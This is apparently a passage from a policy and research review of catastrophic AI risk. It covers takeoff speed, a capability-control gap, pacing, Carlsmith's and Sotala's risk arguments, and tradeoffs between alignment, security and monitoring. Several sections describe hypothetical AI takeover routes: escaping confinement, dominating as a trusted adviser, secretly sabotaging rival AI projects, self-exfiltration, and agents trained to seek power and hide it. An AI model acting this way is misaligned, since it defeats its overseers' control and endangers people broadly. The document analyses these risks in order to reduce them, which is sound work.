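The argument assumes that chip production would continue at the same rate. Companies that could not train better models might order fewer chips, and governments could limit how many chips go into AI research after the pause. Using the chips to serve customers would not prevent an overhang, because a company can quickly move them back to research. The argument also assumes that the overhang would add more risk than people could remove during the delay. Two years might be enough to protect models from theft or find a reliable test for deception, and a faster takeoff with such safeguards could be less dangerous than a slower one without them.

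Hardware overhang is therefore a strong objection to a pause that stops only the training of new models and ends all at once. The objection is much weaker if the pause also covers chips, or if developers may speed up only in small steps afterward.

### Safety work done by AI

AI could also speed up AI safety work. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the physicist David Deutsch suggested that people's ability to deal with change would grow as technological development sped up. If he is right, people with much better tools might be able to manage a takeoff that seems impossibly fast today.

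There is some evidence for this in safety research. Anthropic gave its models and two human researchers an open problem in AI safety, with five to seven days to work on it. The models improved performance by 97% and the researchers by 23%, according to Fist and colleagues. The result shows that AI can contribute a lot when a score indicates whether an idea works, but many alignment questions have no such score. If an AI says its successor is honest, people need some independent way to check, and the AI may be the only one that understands the successor well enough to judge.

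In cybersecurity, AI developers can give defenders a head start, so that they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tools. Fist and colleagues mention Anthropic's Project Glasswing and a US government programme that gives early access to new models for 30 days. They think such advance repair is much harder in biology. Even in cybersecurity, repairs may come too late, because attacks can spread quickly without AI. In 2003, the Slammer worm infected over 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes.

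AI could also advise politicians. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that this might help significantly, but that the speed of human brains and institutional timetables would still limit good decisions. For example, a president who got an excellent analysis in a second might still need a week to persuade her allies.

AI is thus most likely to keep up with the dangers where people can check its work quickly and apply it on a computer. Keeping up is hardest where it requires physical work or trust between people.

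### Speed and the gap

Sienicki and Sienicki express the problem as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control:

gap = capability − control

Control here means how well developers, governments and technical systems can together understand, monitor and stop AI. If AI's capability grows faster than this control, the gap between the two widens.

For example, suppose capability starts at 10 and control at 8. The table shows what happens by the time capability reaches 20.

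| Scenario | Capability gained per year | Control gained per year | Years needed | Control at the end | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff, control lags behind | 2 | 1 | 5 | 13 | 7 |
| Fast takeoff, both five times as fast | 10 | 5 | 1 | 13 | 7 |
| Fast takeoff, control no faster than before | 10 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Fast takeoff, control keeps up | 10 | 10 | 1 | 18 | 2 |

If capability and control both advance five times as fast, the gap between them reaches the same size sooner. A fast takeoff in which control keeps up ends with a smaller gap than a slow takeoff in which control lags. The most important factor is how much control improves for each step in capability, and speed is dangerous mainly because many forms of control cannot speed up.

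Speed can still matter when the relative rates are the same. If people take three months to notice a problem, capability rises by 0.5 points before they notice in the slow takeoff and by 2.5 points in the fast one. A system that was easy to stop when the problem began may no longer be easy to stop by the time someone finds it.

The numbers are invented, and Sienicki and Sienicki stress that neither quantity has an agreed scale. They also warn that a widening gap doesn't prove disaster will follow, because safeguards may have margin to spare, and that a constant gap may have been unsafe from the start. The example is useful for comparing arguments about speed, but not for calculating the risk.

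### What speed does to each risk

A fast takeoff affects the main categories of risk differently.

| Risk | Problems with a fast takeoff | Problems with a slow takeoff | Likely effect of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Fewer small failures to learn from, and less time to react to them | More systems in more places, and a false sense of security | Worse |
| Misuse | New weapons may arrive before physical defences | Attackers have more years to try | Worse in biology, unclear in cybersecurity |
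| Races | A small lead may become decisive, so rivals rush or attack | More rivals catch up, and careful developers lose business for longer | Worse between states, unclear between companies |
| Gradual loss of influence | Leaders hand decisions to AI because they cannot keep up | Dependence grows through steps that each seem harmless | Unclear |

The argument that a fast takeoff makes risks harder to manage is clearest for accidents. Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures, which takes time even if the next version is ready. A fast takeoff may leave no time for this, though even in a slow one people could waste the time they have.

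A fast takeoff makes misuse harder to manage when defences must be physically made and deployed, so biology looks worse than cybersecurity. The risk of a coup is closer to the biological case because safeguards may also come slowly. Legislators may need years to agree on who can command automated soldiers, but a government could install new software in its drones overnight.

In a race, a fast takeoff turns the same head start into a larger lead in capability. This gives the leading company more room for precautions, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But a government that expects its rival's lead to become permanent within weeks has more reason to sabotage the project immediately, which makes a fast race between nuclear powers especially dangerous.

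In a fast takeoff, people could lose influence to AI rapidly instead of gradually. A minister who faces a new crisis every day may let AI decide because no human can read the reports in time. But hospitals and power companies might not have had time to become dependent on AI, so people could still run them without it. A slow takeoff would give voters more time both to object to such dependence and to get used to it.

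### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who in 2018 expected a slow takeoff, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026. In a statement about the role, he wrote that there was a "meaningful risk" of rapid acceleration leading to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

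Christiano's argument is partly about speed. He said that after full automation, algorithms could improve more in six months than they have in the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Progress this fast would make alignment harder and a failure more damaging. Training by reward could also teach AI agents to seek power and hide what they are doing.

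Christiano is very uncertain about the timing. OpenAI had predicted that AI could be capable of fully automating AI research within 18 months, while his own range was several months to several years, according to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could ‘kill’ most people*. His statement is notably less hopeful than his view in 2019, but it is one expert's judgement, and much of it depends on disputed evidence about an intelligence explosion.

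In lectures that November, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, according to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). The estimate assumes no serious precautions, and he hoped for something better. He thought developers should probably slow down immediately, until they had the security and rules that would let them slow down later, when it would matter most.

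Christiano argues against waiting until the middle of an explosion to slow down, because slowing down then could be very harmful. Thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes him as saying that if a company built a very powerful AI and held it back for safety reasons, there is a good chance that someone would steal it or that it would leak. A careful company could then do all its safety tests while a thief ran the same model without any. Security therefore has to improve before such a delay, or the delay may mainly help the least careful people.

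### Pacing as a remedy

If the main problem is that safeguards cannot keep up, slowing the growth of AI capabilities is an obvious remedy. Employees of AI companies asked for the means to do this in July 2026, and in August the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, published an assessment of the idea by Fist and colleagues. They found the word "pacing" vague, since it could cover many policies, and warned that slower progress could delay economic growth and new cures. They agreed that the dangers were serious enough to prepare for, although the evidence for them was limited.

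Fist and colleagues propose a conditional version, in which experts would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, it would have an incentive to move staff and chips away from that research and towards making AI safer, strengthening society's defences or helping people use existing AI. Progress could still be much faster than today. The main aim is to avoid daily jumps as large as that of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was much better at hacking than earlier models.

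Moving resources to control matters as much as the delay. In the earlier example, slowing capability growth from 10 points a year to 2 reduces the final gap from 11 points to 7, if control gains 1 point a year in either case. If the freed staff and chips doubled the growth of control to 2 points a year, the final gap would be only 2 points.

A conditional rule also lets people who disagree about the future support the same policy. Someone who doubts that an intelligence explosion is possible should expect that the threshold will never be crossed, and so would lose little by supporting the rule. But Fist and colleagues do not say where the thresholds should be, which is the hardest part. If a threshold is too high, the rule could take effect after the explosion had begun, and if it is too low, the rule would delay useful research for no benefit. Fist and colleagues also ask how long governments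 would have to decide if progress were exponential.

They recommend 23 preparatory measures that would be worthwhile even if automated research turned out to be harmless. For example, they want Congress to give the government's AI testing centre at least $84 million a year, and industry and government to develop technology to verify what a data centre is doing. They also say no measure should systematically put more cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage. They fear that without such preparation, a frightened public might demand something cruder, such as a ban on new data centres.

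Some of their recommendations may work against each other, as in Amodei's plan. They want tighter chip controls to extend the American lead, but they also want China to help develop guidelines and verification methods.

China might slow down somewhat even without an agreement. The Center for AI Safety argues that Chinese companies often copy American capabilities by training their models on the output of American ones, a technique called distillation, so they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. This would weaken the usual objection that China would overtake the United States. The effect would be weaker in a long pause, since Chinese companies could put more effort into their own research.

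Pacing also requires someone with the power to slow companies down, and that power can be abused. Chan and colleagues warn that under badly designed rules, a government could slow every company except one it favoured. That company could then gain the decisive lead that pacing was supposed to prevent. A safer rule would apply the same published thresholds to every developer, including the government's own projects, and let independent inspectors check compliance.

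## How the risks combine

Slowing AI companies down could make accidents less likely but also help someone seize power. Any assessment of the total danger from AI therefore has to consider how the risks depend on one another, and whether a remedy for one makes another worse.

Arguments about the total risk usually take one of two forms. In a conjunctive argument, a catastrophe happens only if every step holds, so the chances multiply. Six independent steps with an 80% chance each give an overall chance of 26% (0.8^6). In a disjunctive argument, any one of several routes is enough to cause a catastrophe. If three independent routes have a 5% chance each, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is about 14% (1 − 0.95^3). But if the three happen together or not at all, perhaps because they all depend on the same breakthrough, the chance is 5%.

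### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates how likely misaligned AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. It considers AI that makes plans, understands what it could gain from power over people, and outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. The argument requires all its premises to be true, and Carlsmith estimates the probability of each one assuming the earlier ones are true.

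| Premise | Estimate | Chance that all premises so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such AI by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build a version that would not seek power in unintended ways than one that would, but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power after release and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
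| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The table shows which premises lead people to different totals. Carlsmith noted that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so there is a large gap between the fourth premise and the fifth. Someone who accepted all his other numbers but saw only a 5% chance that the damage would grow enough to meet the fifth premise would put the total at 0.6%.

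Carlsmith had limited confidence in his 5% estimate. When he tried low and high estimates for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also left out misuse, so the 5% doesn't cover all the danger from AI. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises.

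His original numbers are now mostly of historical interest. Companies already compete to build AI agents that plan and act, which makes the second premise seem much more likely than it did in 2021. Treating the first two premises as certain and keeping his other four estimates gives a combined probability of 9.9%.

### Sotala's alternative routes

Sotala came to think that writers on AI risk relied too much on one story, in which a research group builds an AGI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, agreed with critics that such a specific story contains many details that might not come true. His answer was that many other stories end just as badly. The post summarises a chapter he wrote for a book edited by Yampolskiy, which sets out these alternatives:

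| Question | Alternatives |
|---|---|
| How great an advantage does the AI gain? | Decisive (enough to dominate the world) or major (enough to cause a global catastrophe) |
| How strong must it be before it turns against people? | Anything from very weak to very strong |
| Where does its power come from? | One AI's takeoff, a takeoff by many AIs together, a single crucial ability, or a gradual shift of power |
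| How does it become free to act? | It escapes, its owners release it, or it stays confined but is effectively in control |
| How many AIs are involved? | One or several |

An AI might cause a catastrophe without being superintelligent. It could be mediocre at most things, as long as it was good enough at biological warfare, hacking or manipulating people. How good it would have to be depends on the world's defences.

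A confined AI might not have to escape. Its owners could release it because they wanted to make money, were confident in its values, or were close to death and had little to lose. It could also end up in charge while still confined, if employees were afraid to ignore advice that had never been wrong. In one of Sotala's scenarios, Google follows such an adviser until it is too powerful for anyone to stop, while code written by the adviser quietly sabotages other companies' AI projects.

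A weak AI could be more dangerous when there are several AIs. If a misaligned AI expects a rival to strike first, it might attack despite a slim chance of success, because waiting could leave it with no chance at all. Sotala imagines many such AIs attacking early and doing catastrophic damage before people contain them.

His argument is only partly disjunctive, because an AI still needs dangerous abilities, the freedom to use them and a reason to turn against people. But there are several ways to meet each requirement, which makes each one more likely to be met. Suppose each requirement can be met in two independent ways, each with a 50% chance. A story that names one way for each requirement has a 12.5% chance of coming true (0.5^3), but the chance that all three are met somehow is 42% (0.75^3). The argument is a good reply to critics who reject the whole danger because one story is far-fetched.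 It is less of a challenge to Carlsmith, whose premises do not specify how an AI would gain power.

### How the shape can decide the answer

An analyst who knows little about AI might call every necessary step "likely", at 80%, and every possible route "unlikely", at 5%. The total probability then depends mainly on how many steps or routes the analyst lists, even though both numbers sound moderate.

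| Items on the list | Chance that every step holds | Chance that at least one route leads to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 14% |
| 6 | 26% | 26% |
| 12 | 7% | 46% |

Without learning anything new about AI, a sceptic can therefore lower the estimated risk by dividing a scenario into more steps, and a worried person can raise it by naming more routes to catastrophe.

Splitting a route to catastrophe into narrower routes should not change the total risk. If terrorists have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe with an AI-designed pathogen, the chances for viruses, bacteria and everything else have to add up to about 5%. An analyst who gives 5% to each of three kinds of pathogen nearly triples the estimate only because the route was split. Sotala's alternatives give 48 combinations, not counting those for when an AI turns against people. If each combination had an independent 1% chance,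 the total would be 38%. Sotala's summary gives no probabilities, so it supports the claim that there are many routes but not any particular estimate of the total risk.

The routes to power in Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) also overlap. The paper points out that an AI that had gradually gained a great deal of power could still find a way to suddenly make itself far more powerful. Adding the probabilities of a gradual and a sudden rise would count that AI twice.

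A more common error in conjunctive arguments is to treat connected steps as independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company releases a dangerous AI, and a 20% chance that a government would fail to contain one. Multiplying these gives a 10% chance that both happen. But a company is more likely to release a dangerous AI in a country with weak regulators, who are also less likely to contain it. If the chance of failure after a release is therefore 60%, the right answer is 30%. Carlsmith correctly asked for the chance of each premise given the earlier ones, but he warned that people may struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true.

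To check whether the number of premises had affected his result, Carlsmith reduced them to three, with estimates of 65%, 35% and 20%. The result was again about 5%. He considered this a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

He also restated this conjunctive argument for catastrophe as a disjunctive argument for safety, in which humanity avoids the catastrophe if any one of six things goes right. Pessimists can similarly list everything that survival requires, such as careful developers, competent governments and secure laboratories. Multiplying the chances of meeting each requirement exaggerates the danger if one cause, such as a public that takes the risk seriously, would improve all of them.

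The risks in a disjunctive argument can share an assumption that is easy to miss. When Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued against racing, they called their five catastrophic risks independent, but they acknowledged in a footnote that all five might be said to assume a large increase in AI's abilities. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving and, if it does, each of the five risks has an independent 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each risk then has a 20% chance overall. Treating these overall chances as independent would give a 67% chance of at least one catastrophe, which is higher than the chance that AGI arrives. The correct figure is 46%. This error doesn't weaken their case against racing, because people who want to race to AGI already expect it to arrive, but it would matter to anyone who used their list to estimate the total danger.

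### Harms that set each other off

Both shapes can leave out a catastrophe that no single route would have caused alone. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, calls this a "hot mess". Barak is optimistic about AI, but he guesses that if it turns out very badly, a combination of problems will be the cause.

In his example, people blame AI for job losses and turn against it, so companies build fewer data centres. Computing power becomes scarce and goes to the richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, and the US government panics and stops the public release of new models. From then on, only the laboratories and the security services have the best AI. China hears rumours about it and starts a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary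 advantage and attacks.

An analyst who considered job losses, terrorism and secrecy separately could correctly judge that none of them was likely to cause a catastrophe alone, and still underestimate the combined danger. The same is true of Kasirzadeh's scenario of accumulating harms. Barak adds that the government's response to one danger helps to cause another. His story has many steps, so it is unlikely to happen exactly as he tells it, but remedies also conflict in more ordinary cases.

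### AI that obeys the wrong people

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warned that alignment can make misuse easier because many alignment methods let developers adjust a model's behaviour quite precisely, for good or bad purposes. For example, researchers can strengthen a trait such as honesty by finding the patterns inside a model that correspond to it and amplifying them, but they can use the same method to make the model less honest. The researchers who introduced constitutional AI, which trains a model on feedback from another AI, acknowledged that it makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

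Alignment research can reduce total risk by less than the takeover risk it removes, because people can still misuse an aligned AGI. Suppose the first AGI is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. If it is misaligned, there is a 20% chance that it takes over, and if it is aligned, there is a 5% chance that someone uses it to cause a catastrophe. The total risk is 12.5%, with 10 percentage points from takeover and 2.5 from misuse. If research made the AGI certain to be aligned, the takeover risk would fall to zero but the misuse risk would double, leaving a total risk of 5%. Alignment is well worth having in this example, but with other numbers the gain could disappear.

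Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider several ways to reduce this tradeoff. Developers could try to align an AI with everyone's interests instead of one group's, so that it would refuse to help one person dominate the rest. But many safety researchers also want people to be able to correct an AI's goals, which would let a criminal who gained control of it change them too. Research on robustness, which makes a model's behaviour more stable, may help against users who try to trick it. But if developers chose the model's goals badly, a perfectly robust model would also be harder to correct.

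Protecting a model from theft avoids much of this conflict. It keeps thieves from using alignment methods to make the model serve them, without making the model less obedient to its owners. Some of these protections would also make it harder for a misaligned AI to copy itself out of the laboratory. Chin lists stronger model security only as a measure against intentional harm, which understates its value. However, model security does not stop a developer from misusing its own AI.

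### One project instead of many

Governments could end a race to build AGI by merging the competitors into one project. This would make an accident less likely, because the project would no longer have to skip precautions to stay ahead. But it would also make it easier for the project's leaders to seize power, since they would control the most powerful AI in the world and no rival could restrain them.

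A pause could have a milder version of the same effect. Barak compares it to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entrenched the position of countries that had tested nuclear weapons before it was signed. A ban on training better models could protect the leading companies from newcomers, and the inspectors who enforced it might need very intrusive powers. If companies could still sell their existing models, they might compete harder for customers during the ban. Barak still thinks governments should consider a pause that they can verify.

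Other measures slow a race without putting one group in charge. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung look for "uniform improvements", which reduce the risks of both takeover and misuse. Their candidates include risk assessments by outsiders with full access to the models, clear liability for harm, and requirements that companies know their customers. Such rules can apply to many competing developers, who can then still restrain one another.

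Protecting models from theft could also help. A company that expects a rival to steal its model has only a short lead, however good its research. If it could protect the model, it would have more time for precautions and less need for a merger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that by 2025 AI companies had generally reached the second or third of five security levels. Only the fifth would stop a determined operation by a well-resourced state, and they doubt that a few months of quick fixes could bring a company even to the fourth.

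Better security also makes it easier for one country to dominate the others, because the leader keeps its advantage longer if nobody can steal its model. A government that pays for better security therefore has good reason to let outside inspectors into the laboratories it protects, even though each inspector might leak something.

### Models that anyone can download

Developers can avoid concentrating power by publishing their models' weights. Independent researchers can then study the models, small companies can build on them, and no single owner can cut off everyone else's access. But anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back if it turns out to be dangerous. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are uncertain whether publishing the most powerful models would do more good than harm, and expect that in some realistic situations it would reduce one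 risk and increase another.

Whether misuse or concentrated power is the greater risk depends largely on what the model can do. Concentrated power may well matter more for a model that writes essays. But if a model could guide a novice through making a virus, a single bad user may be enough to cause damage that the benefits to a million honest users would not undo.

A developer can also let the public use a model but keep the weights private. Barak favours wide access because he fears a world where only a chosen few have the best AI. He argues that monitoring can deter attackers better than refusals can. A North Korean intelligence officer loses little if an American model refuses to help him, but he might not ask if he expected the company to notice and expose his plan. Barak's employer profits from wide access, but his point about deterrence is sound as long as the company can tell an attack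 from ordinary research.

This compromise works only if the weights stay secret. A thief gets a model without monitoring, while honest researchers and defenders don't get the weights, so theft spreads the means of attack without giving much power to anyone else. Securing the weights therefore makes wide access safer, but it can't help with models that developers have already published. DNA screening and vaccines would help whichever model an attacker used.

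### Watching for attackers

Monitoring creates a further conflict. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* notes that many risks seem to need contradictory remedies. Its example is stopping terrorists while keeping surveillance from spreading beyond its original purpose. A company that deletes every conversation immediately may miss someone who spends months planning an attack, but keeping them all could let a government search them to find its critics.

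Barak proposes letting AI do the monitoring. Only the AI would read the conversations, it would report only what its published instructions allowed, and the company would delete the data after a fixed time. This would protect privacy better than human readers would, but whoever controls the instructions could change them. A government might need only new instructions to search for dissidents instead of terrorists, so courts or legislators would have to be able to check which instructions were in force.

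Some protections against terrorists require much less surveillance. A company that makes DNA can check an order for dangerous sequences without reading anything else the customer has written, and an AI laboratory can guard its models without watching the public.
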